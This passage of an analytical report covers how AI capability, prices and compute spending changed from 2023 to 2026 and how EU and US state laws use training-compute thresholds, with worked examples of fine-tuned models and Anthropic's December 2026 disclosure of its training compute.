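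The result holds for benchmark scores, but Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Its own table offers some support for this. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o by more than eight points on GPQA Diamond, but on LM Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, it was rated 1,258, compared with 1,343 for GPT-4o and 1,275 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

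Small models also score unevenly across exams. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, 12 points above GPT-4o, but 52% on MMLU-Pro, 22 points below GPT-4o. Tuning may explain part of this difference. A small model also has less room to store facts, and MMLU-Pro covers many more subjects than GPQA Diamond.

Keeping the questions secret is one way to test whether models were tuned to a benchmark. A comparison across 17 benchmarks put open models four to six months behind the closed frontier on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. If small models fall behind by as much on private tests, the true single-GPU lag would be closer to a year than to six months. That is still much shorter than the time legislatures usually take to revise a threshold. Small models trailed furthest on LM Arena, but their best ratings there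 rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Most users rent models, so the price of an answer determines how widely a capability spreads among them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of a given score falls. They collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 from Internet Archive copies of a comparison website and took the lowest price for each model. They got each model's benchmark score and token count from Epoch AI, then multiplied tokens by price to find the cost of running the whole test. For GPQA Diamond, they had 138 prices for 93 models.

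They then fitted the equation

log(price) = a + b x logit(score) + c x t,

where t is time and logit(score) is the logarithm of the score divided by its distance from 100%. The logit gives more weight to gains near the top, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient c shows how fast the price falls when the score stays the same. For the main estimate, they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer who cared only about those two things would ignore it. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. With all models included, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two.

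Prices fall because chips improve, algorithms improve, and competition reduces sellers' profits. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so sellers should find it hard to charge much more than the cost of running them. They then divided the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year that they attribute to algorithms.

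If chips deliver about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, hardware and algorithms together explain a price drop of a little over fourfold. Competition would then account for the remaining factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.4. This split is approximate, since part of the factor of 3 attributed to algorithms may also come from competition, which a16z argues reduced profit margins among hosts of open models.

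Prices fell fastest for the most capable models. Among those with the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may lower prices more for stronger models. Prices of closed models that scored 40 to 60% dropped suddenly, with no matching drop for open ones, which suggests that competition sometimes played a large part. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, Gundlach's team had data on only 19 models, too few to rule out that prices had not fallen at all.

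Epoch AI had earlier found that the price of matching particular models on six benchmarks fell much faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the most recent year of data, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

Epoch AI's estimate compares the price per token, while Gundlach and colleagues' compares the price of completing a test. Because reasoning models write many more tokens, the price per token can fall while the price of a result rises. Gundlach and colleagues' data also began a year later, after the first steep cuts, and covered many more models. The price of completing a test matters more to a user who wants a task done, so 5 to 10 is the better general figure. Some tasks still got cheaper much faster. On one set of unusual machine-learning problems, the cost of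 reaching a given score halved about every two months, a drop of about 64-fold a year.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked prices within tiers and found much slower declines. Token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, which are yearly falls of about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold. A tier's price falls slowly because its models also become more capable, much as computer makers in Bell's account kept the price of a class steady and raised its performance.

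### Gemini 4 Neon and Amazon's Ergo

Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the model scored 59 on an index of coding agents, programs in which a model writes and tests software on its own. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 58. Neon cost $6.86 per task, compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2. Each model ran in its own company's coding tool, so the results reflect the tools as well as the models.

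Neon's price does not directly measure the computation it uses. On a broader index, Neon cost 17% less per task than Google's slightly weaker Gemini 4 Carbon at its standard price. Neon generated about 15% more tokens, so the saving came entirely from its 25% lower price per token. Until the end of November, Google was selling Carbon at half its standard price, which would have made Carbon cheaper per task than Neon. Neon generated text about twice as fast, which may mean that each token takes less computation. But Google's pricing decisions could account for much of the difference in price, and the compute used to train either model cannot be inferred from the price.

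Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was cheaper still and had open weights. Amazon (2026) tested it on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. Ergo passed 65.4% of them, compared with 85.3% for Opus 5.5. Ergo cost $1.41 per task, a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, and finished about 3.5 times as fast.

The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) points out that a buyer should compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review. Dividing each model's cost by its pass rate gives about $2.16 per success for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus 5.5, which shrinks Ergo's advantage from tenfold to under eightfold. If an engineer has to check every attempt, Opus 5.5 becomes cheaper once each check costs more than about $40. This calculation assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, which favors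 Ergo because the tasks it fails are probably the harder ones.

Ergo's distance from the frontier depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 (previous generation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding tasks | 74.2 | 71.3 | 69.2 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 | 55.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 13.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 6.3 |
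| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 | 7.3 |

Ergo beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but the models' scores there were close. GPT-5.5, a generation older, was only two points behind Opus 5.5, so a cheap model can match the frontier on this test without being as capable. The private tasks are harder to tune for, but they come from Amazon's own businesses and may suit Amazon's model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored below Ergo on the private tasks but above it on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

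Cheap models are weakest on very long tasks, but Ergo, an open-weight model, passed nearly three times as many of them as GPT-5.5, a closed model from the previous generation. It passed about a third as many as Opus 5.5.

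## Whether the gains have gone into stronger or cheaper systems, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies used better chips and algorithms both to build stronger models and to sell existing levels of ability for less. The price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by about a year or less. The leading companies also increased their spending on compute several-fold each year, and in 2026 they added new classes of model above their previous best.

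### Spending at the frontier

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is triple its 2025 spending.

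These totals include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference, so about 60% went into developing models. Development spending covers experiments, abandoned runs and several models a year, so it can grow much faster than the compute used in any single training run. If the largest run had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's rumoured 2 x 10^25 FLOP, it would have reached about 2 x 10^27 by mid-2026. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a twentieth of that amount. Total spending is therefore a poor guide to how many models cross a compute threshold.

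Frontier capability rose faster than before. Epoch AI fitted a line to the reasoning models that set new records on its capability index, the ECI, and found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. For non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the rise was 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

### New classes at the top and lower prices at the bottom

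Until 2026, Anthropic sold three classes of model, with Opus at the top, Sonnet in the middle and Haiku at the bottom. In April 2026, it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a class above Opus, but offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. That June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to the public at twice the price of Opus 4.8 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). OpenAI made a similar addition in its GPT-6 generation, placing a model called Astra above Sol, its previous top class.

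The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens, for input and then output. The prices come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and other company price lists, and from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. The table leaves out OpenAI's Pro models, which use more compute for each answer and cost more.

| Company and date | Top class | Next class | Smallest class |
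|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Opus 4.1: $15 / $75 | Sonnet 4.5: $3 / $15 | Haiku 4.5: $1 / $5 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Mythos Preview: $25 / $125 | Opus 4.6: $5 / $25 | Haiku 4.5: $1 / $5 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Fable 5: $10 / $50 | Opus 4.8: $5 / $25 | Haiku 4.5: $1 / $5 |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 | Opus 5.5: $4 / $20 | Haiku 5.5: from $0.10 / $0.50 |
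| OpenAI, early July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $5 / $30 | GPT-5.6 Terra: $2.50 / $15 | GPT-5.6 Luna: $1 / $6 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Sol: $2 / $10 | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.50 |

In October 2025, Anthropic's top class cost 15 times as much as its smallest. By December 2026 the ratio was 80 at both companies. Anthropic's ratio rose mostly because the price of Haiku, its smallest class, fell tenfold. Its top model, Fable 5.2, costs twice as much as the current Opus but about half as much as Opus did in 2025. Opus also became stronger as its price fell. Opus 4.1 scored 144 on the ECI in August 2025, and Opus 5 scored 162 in July 2026 at a third of the price.

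Price is a weak guide to a model's size. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much as Opus, which suggested a model about five times as large. Two months later, Anthropic sold an upgraded version, Mythos 5, for less than half the price of the preview. Model size can't explain such a quick cut, which probably owes more to better serving software, a lower profit margin or both.

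The new class's lead over Opus was also brief. Anthropic released Opus 5 about six weeks after Fable 5, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run and better at many tasks. The two models are less than a point apart on the ECI, well within the margin of error.

OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% at the end of July 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna does work comparable to that of the previous year's frontier models at about 6% of the cost and nearly nine times the speed. That would be a 17-fold fall in cost in a year, faster than the general rate, but the figure comes from a sales announcement. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with software changes that cut serving costs by 20% and with experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together these would lower costs by only about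 30%. The rest of Luna's price cut must come from other improvements or a smaller margin, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) cites growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

### More computation for each task

Developers and their customers can also use cheaper computation to run a model for longer on each task. OpenAI's Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 2 to 3 ECI points above the standard versions released on the same days. That gap equals about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

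Agents gain much more, because they can use extra tokens to explore, test their work and fix mistakes. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the token limit for frontier models from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took 50 million.

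AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. For cybersecurity tasks, the horizon at the current frontier was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the higher limit, so among models released over the past year, the horizon rose about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A test with a low limit understates both what the newest models can do and how far ahead of older models they are.

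AISI found the link between human working time and tokens only in cybersecurity and software, where an agent can run its code and see whether it works. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

Lower token prices make long runs affordable to more people. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, 50 million input tokens cost $400 if they are all new and $20 if the model is rereading text that OpenAI has stored. At GPT-6 Luna's price, they cost $5 if new and $0.50 if stored. Output tokens cost extra for both models. AISI's results are for frontier models, so a small model like Luna may not gain as much from a long run.

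Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while worldwide AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure combines chip sales with how well the chips run agents, so part of the growth comes from better use of the hardware.

### The case that cheap models will catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap between rich and poor developers will eventually close. They compare a leader whose training budget grows every year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. The starting point is a scaling law of the Chinchilla type:

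L(C) = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where 1.7 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human text is never fully predictable. Only the first term improves with compute, and it shrinks towards zero.

Both developers benefit from better chips, which deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which multiply the value of each operation by 2.8. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. After t years, the difference between their losses is

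gap = 0.85 x [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)],

where 3.92 is 1.4 x 2.8, and 14 is 3.92 x 3.57.

| Years | Leader's training budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | about $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | about $195 billion | 0.03 |

The leader pulls ahead at first. Later its loss is so close to the minimum that even huge budgets barely reduce it, while the meek developer's loss is still falling. After ten years, $1,000 buys about 3 x 10^21 FLOP, far below any legal threshold for general-purpose models. The model therefore predicts that developers spending very little will eventually come close to the frontier without notifying any regulator.

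Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the leader has a large advantage a "governance window". While it lasts, regulators can concentrate on a few companies, and those companies can learn to handle powerful models safely before everyone has them. A cautious developer that invested heavily would have more time for safety research. But the same few companies could also accumulate a great deal of power. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the paper, adds that the largest advantages may already be in the past.

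In a second version of their model, Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who pays a fixed price to run an AI model. They assume that the user can run a model nine times larger each year for the same price, based on how fast inference has become cheaper. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger corresponds to a hundred times more training compute, so this user catches up much sooner than the meek developer.

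These predictions depend on several assumptions:

- **The exponent.** With the smaller exponent from the 2020 scaling laws, the leader's advantage peaks after about ten years instead of three.
- **Equal access to better algorithms.** The later study by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the largest gains appear only in large runs. If algorithms help the $1,000 developer only 1.9-fold a year, roughly the rate measured in small experiments, the gap after ten years is 0.17 instead of 0.09.
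- **Loss as a measure of ability.** Small differences in loss can hide large differences in skill, and a task that takes several correct steps in a row preserves the leader's advantage for longer.

Gundlach and colleagues concede that reinforcement learning and synthetic data could break the model. The model describes systems that learn to predict a fixed body of human text and have little left to gain once they have nearly mastered it. A system that learns by trying tasks does not face that limit. Gundlach and colleagues also note that in a contest between opponents, such as a game, a small advantage can decide who wins.

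### The case that efficiency raises spending

Early in 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap training run, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. Epoch AI argued in an essay that they would buy more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already made the same point by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Epoch AI considers the comparison misleading, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use.

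Epoch AI relies instead on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from one good to another when relative prices change. In the standard model, if the price of AI halves, the ratio of spending on AI to spending on everything else changes by a factor of

2^(σ − 1),

where σ is the elasticity. If σ is 2, AI's share of spending roughly doubles. If σ is 0.5, it falls by about 30%. Efficiency therefore raises AI's share when AI can easily replace other inputs, above all human labour.

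The performance effect also makes large training runs more worthwhile, though Epoch AI notes that this depends on the method. Distillation mostly helps developers that are catching up, while DeepSeek's main innovations should also improve the largest models.

The essay's main warning comes from the history of computers. Spending on computing rose from almost nothing to about 1% of American GDP by 2000 as prices fell sharply, then dropped to about 0.6%. Epoch AI suggests that buyers had most of what they wanted, much as few people need a second phone. It expects AI spending to avoid a similar decline only if AI keeps opening up new kinds of work. Wages are about 60% of GDP, so a system that could replace most workers would have a market a hundred times larger than today's market for computing hardware.

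### The gap between top and cheap models in 2025 and 2026

The two arguments are partly compatible, because spending can rise while each extra dollar buys less. They differ on what the leaders gain from that spending. Meek Models implies that the gap should already have peaked or be close to its peak, while Epoch AI's argument implies that the leaders should keep reaching new capabilities, at least until buyers have all the AI they can use.

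The spending data support Epoch AI's view. Compute budgets grew three- to fourfold a year while a given capability became far cheaper. Borrowing explains part of the growth in budgets. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in November 2025, its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout. But customers have since paid for much more AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to over $40 billion, and that Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Efficiency gains had not left chips idle, since Todd found that the cost of renting AI chips, which normally falls by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months that spring.

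The table uses Epoch AI's index to roughly measure the gap between the fitted line for the frontier and four open-weight models that each fit on one gaming card. The last column gives the time since that line passed each model's score.

| Date | Small open-weight model | ECI | Points below the frontier line | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Google's Gemma 2 27B | 122.4 | 9 | about 16 |
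| March 2025 | Google's Gemma 3 27B | 130.8 | 13 | about 9 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | 136.8 | 13 | about 11 |
| April 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 145.0 | 15 | about 12 |

The gap in points has grown, although the lag in months has no clear trend. This can happen because models that stay a year behind the frontier fall further behind in points when frontier progress speeds up. The figures for 2025 probably overstate the gap, since the index has no scores for some strong small models, such as QwQ-32B and EXAONE 4.0. Each score also has a margin of error of several points.

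Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. Loss has a floor, so on that scale the leader and follower must converge. The ECI more closely follows M = k ln F + b, where every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. On that scale, a leader whose budget grows 3.57-fold a year pulls further ahead of a follower with a fixed budget every year, without limit. With the slope that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from the Llama models, the gap would widen each year by about two-fifths of the frontier's annual gain. The ECI is the better guide for 2025 and 2026, because reasoning models with nearly the same pretraining loss differed greatly in capability.

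The Meek Models argument holds up better when applied to running a model. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 156.2 in July 2026, the same as GPT-5.3 Codex, which had led the index five months earlier. Luna trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by about 5 points. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5 mini trailed it by 4 points. GPT-5 mini's price then was close to Luna's after the July 2026 cut. So customers with small budgets have stayed close to the frontier, but they haven't moved any closer.

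Gundlach and colleagues found a similar split in their data from early 2025. Models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens were catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. For open models with a fixed number of parameters, the gap was constant or growing, and the researchers called the evidence inconclusive.

Luna's low price is weak evidence of how much compute OpenAI used to train it. A rich company can put a great deal of compute into a small model, or first train a large one for it to learn from. The meek developer in the model can do neither. For a compute threshold, the time by which single-GPU models trail the leaders matters more than the gap in points, because a regulator worried about a particular ability needs to know when models below the threshold will have it, however far the leaders have advanced by then.

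### Comparison with Bell's computer classes

AI companies have followed all three of Bell's paths within a single product range, by holding a price, building bigger systems and offering cheaper ones. Anthropic kept Sonnet's price at $3 and $15 from May 2025 to February 2026, while Sonnet's ECI score rose from 142 to 152. It also started a more expensive class with Mythos and cut the price of its smallest class by 90%.

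New classes have therefore formed at the top, while at the bottom companies have mostly made an existing class much cheaper. None of these classes is a full computer class in Bell's sense, which requires its own software, network and kind of user. A customer who moves from Fable to Haiku uses the same software and changes little more than the model's name. Models that people download and run on their own machines come closer, since they have their own software and can attract users who cannot or will not send data to a supplier.

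Easy switching also explains why prices for the top models have fallen. A cheaper computer saved Bell's mainframe customers little, because their software and running costs outweighed the price of the machine. Someone who rents a model to sort millions of documents pays almost entirely for tokens, so an 80% price cut saves nearly 80% of the bill. On a long programming task, an engineer's time checking the result can cost more than the tokens. As with the mainframes, a lower price then saves the customer little, and they gain more from a model that fails less often.

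## Frontier models below the legal lines, 2025 to December 2026

A model trained with 5 x 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic-risk model in the European Union but falls outside California's frontier AI law. The compute thresholds settle most such cases, but the laws also differ on which computation a developer must count. These differences matter more as developers gain more capability from fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning.

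### What each law counts

The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this total includes pretraining, reinforcement learning, other fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that they will cross it. The Act has no revenue test, so a start-up above the threshold has the same core duties as Google.

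Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's Phi-4, though Phi-4 is an extreme case. The Biden administration's order did not count this compute toward its threshold.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation, so the compute total for a student model trained from scratch on a frontier model's outputs starts at zero.

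SB 53 has two tiers of duty, and its revenue test applies only to the upper one, although McKay, in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, describes it as a law for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models at 10^26 FLOP. Any developer above the compute line must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and its employees have whistleblower protection, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. Developers above both the compute and revenue lines must also publish a safety framework and report regularly to the state on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. To meet objections, the bill's authors raised the revenue figure and dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, according to the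 committee's analysis.

The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models "developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. SB 53 gives no official a power like the European Commission's to designate an individual model below its compute threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same 10^26 threshold and a $500 million revenue test. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, much less time than California allows. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed with legislators on amendments that brought the act closer to California's.

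A $5 million floor would have missed the cheapest kind of distillation. Generating a million reasoning traces and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes about 4 x 10^21 FLOP, as calculated in the earlier section on small models. At Heim and Koessler's price of roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, that costs under $3,000.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It follows California's approach to large frontier developers and adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three therefore depend on information from the companies, and a developer that decides a model is below the compute threshold has nothing to report.

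### A fine-tuned model under two readings

Suppose developer A trains a model with 8 x 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. Company B downloads them and spends 3 x 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning to turn the model into a strong software agent. B's legal position depends on whether A's computation counts towards B's total.

| Rule | What it compares | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative count | A's run plus B's, 1.1 x 10^26 FLOP, against 10^26 | Above the line |
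| Non-cumulative count | B's run alone, 3 x 10^25 FLOP, against 10^26 | Below the line |
| EU guidelines | B's run as a share of A's, 37.5%, against one third | B becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model |

SB 53 uses both of the first two rules. It defines a frontier model by cumulative compute, so B's agent is one. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. A used 8 x 10^25 FLOP and B used 3 x 10^25, so under a literal reading the agent has no frontier developer. The duties in SB 53 fall on developers, so nobody would have to report an incident involving the agent.

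The second definition probably exists to protect small users. Under a purely cumulative rule, anyone who briefly fine-tuned a 2 x 10^26 FLOP open-weight model would have trained a frontier model and would owe the state incident reports. California's attorney general could still argue that B "used" A's computation by building on the weights, but that argument would also cover every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model above the line.

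The European guidelines deal with the same problem by using a proportional limit. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of the threshold, about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. In the example, A's model is already above the European threshold, so A has duties whatever B does. B would have avoided becoming a provider by limiting its modification to 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP.

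A threshold set as a proportion of the original training compute also has a weakness, because a little post-training can add a great deal of ability, as it did for o1-high. If B improved A's model by a comparable amount using a tenth of A's compute, B would be far below the one-third threshold and could sell a much more capable model without becoming its provider under European law.

### Reasoning training and the total

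In 2025, Epoch AI argued against using a simple compute total in an essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind, whose own models such thresholds are meant to cover. Besides comparing GPT-4o and o1-high, the essay cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning on top of DeepSeek-V3. R1-Zero scored 10% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, when this training began and 71% after 8,000 steps. The extra training took about a fifth as much compute as the pretraining. If DeepSeek-V3 took about 4 x 10^24 FLOP, the total is roughly 5 x 10^24, or half the European threshold.

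According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training was then growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training kept adding ability with so little compute at larger scales, a developer could stay well below a threshold and still train a model more capable than those the threshold was meant to cover.

Growth that fast would partly correct the problem, since reinforcement learning counts towards the total in both Europe and California. Two tenfold increases in R1-Zero's extra training, from about 8 x 10^23 FLOP, would reach 8 x 10^25, close to the American threshold before any pretraining is counted. The threshold would then cover developers who rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning would still not add the same capability as a FLOP of pretraining. Nobody has a reliable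 conversion rate between them, and Epoch AI expects the rate to depend on the quality of the pretrained model.

Developers also use computation that a simple sum of pretraining and post-training leaves out. Reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, may need millions of sample answers for their own training. OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and grading rubrics. Europe's rule on synthetic data may cover some of this computation, although Epoch AI doubts that regulators can capture such pipelines by counting FLOP.

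A deployed system can improve without further training. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better on a benchmark when it could use tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a model far better at programming by connecting it to other software. Training compute thresholds don't count these gains, and lowering them would not change that.

Epoch AI therefore considers periodic revision insufficient. If better pretraining algorithms were the only change, a regulator could keep up by lowering the threshold every year or so. But when developers change the training process, the same amount of compute can produce very different models. Epoch AI still defended compute as a way to choose which models deserve scrutiny, because it expected new frontier abilities to keep appearing among the developers that spent the most on compute. At the end of 2026, Anthropic published the first substantial evidence from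 inside a leading laboratory on whether such models would also exceed the American threshold.

### Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026

When Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses on 4 December, he and co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. Both said that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Claude.

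Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and said a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without larger training runs. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find those algorithms. According to IT之家, McCandlish also predicted that progress may speed up as AI systems do more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure hurt Anthropic competitively but judged that the issue had become too important to keep it secret.

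Anthropic did not say which models were below 10^26 FLOP or give a total for any of them. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had counted only pretraining. It leaves open whether the company counted synthetic data, reward models or the output of a larger Claude model used to train a smaller one.

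How compute is counted across successive versions could matter as much. If Anthropic builds a new Opus by continuing to train the previous one, California's definition adds the new compute to all the compute used for the old model. A company that counted only the new compute would get a smaller total.

The laws count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, so a training run's total depends on which it uses. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, notes that Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while earlier chips ran twice as fast. The same hours on the same Rubin chips could therefore total 5 x 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits or 2.2 x 10^26 at 8 bits, which are on opposite sides of the American line.

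Vladimir_Nesov also tried to work out which Claude models are above 10^26 and which are below. The statement fits with the Mythos and Fable models being above it, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. The commenter guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it and that Opus 5 may have been. These guesses are based on prices, chip speeds and assumed profit margins, and they change a lot when an assumption changes. The commenter had earlier estimated that pretraining the Opus 4 models took 3 x 10^26 8-bit operations, or about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of compute, and cut the hardware estimate to 25,000 after the disclosure.

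If the guesses are right, Anthropic's statement is consistent with its best model being above the American threshold. Until June 2026, Opus was the strongest model Anthropic sold to the public, so an Opus model could have pushed the frontier while the restricted Mythos Preview was above the line. Opus 5 is more troubling because it scored within a point of Fable 5 on Epoch AI's capability index. If it took less than 10^26 FLOP, it was outside California's definition at release despite being roughly level with the strongest Claude on public sale.

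SB 53 still covers Anthropic despite the disclosure. A single model above the line makes a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would still need a published framework and its employees would keep their whistleblower protection. But incident reports and risk assessments concern frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to submit either to the state for an Opus model below the line, whatever it chose to publish about that model. A rival that used equally efficient methods and never trained a larger model would have no duties under SB 53.

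Nobody outside the other laboratories knows whether such a rival exists. McCandlish said that Anthropic could not see other developers' figures but believed it trained more efficiently than they did. That belief is flattering to Anthropic, but if it is correct, the pattern among Claude models would be less common elsewhere. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 24 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. They based the forecast on industry-wide computing budgets, and Anthropic's statement suggests that at least one leading company used its budget for fewer very large runs than outsiders assumed.

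The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably still covers many of these models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has favoured the same threshold for American laws since June 2026, having called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, which would happen only if some of them took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a range European law already covers. "Considerably less" than 10^26 could also describe a model below both thresholds, and small models such as Haiku are the most likely to be there.

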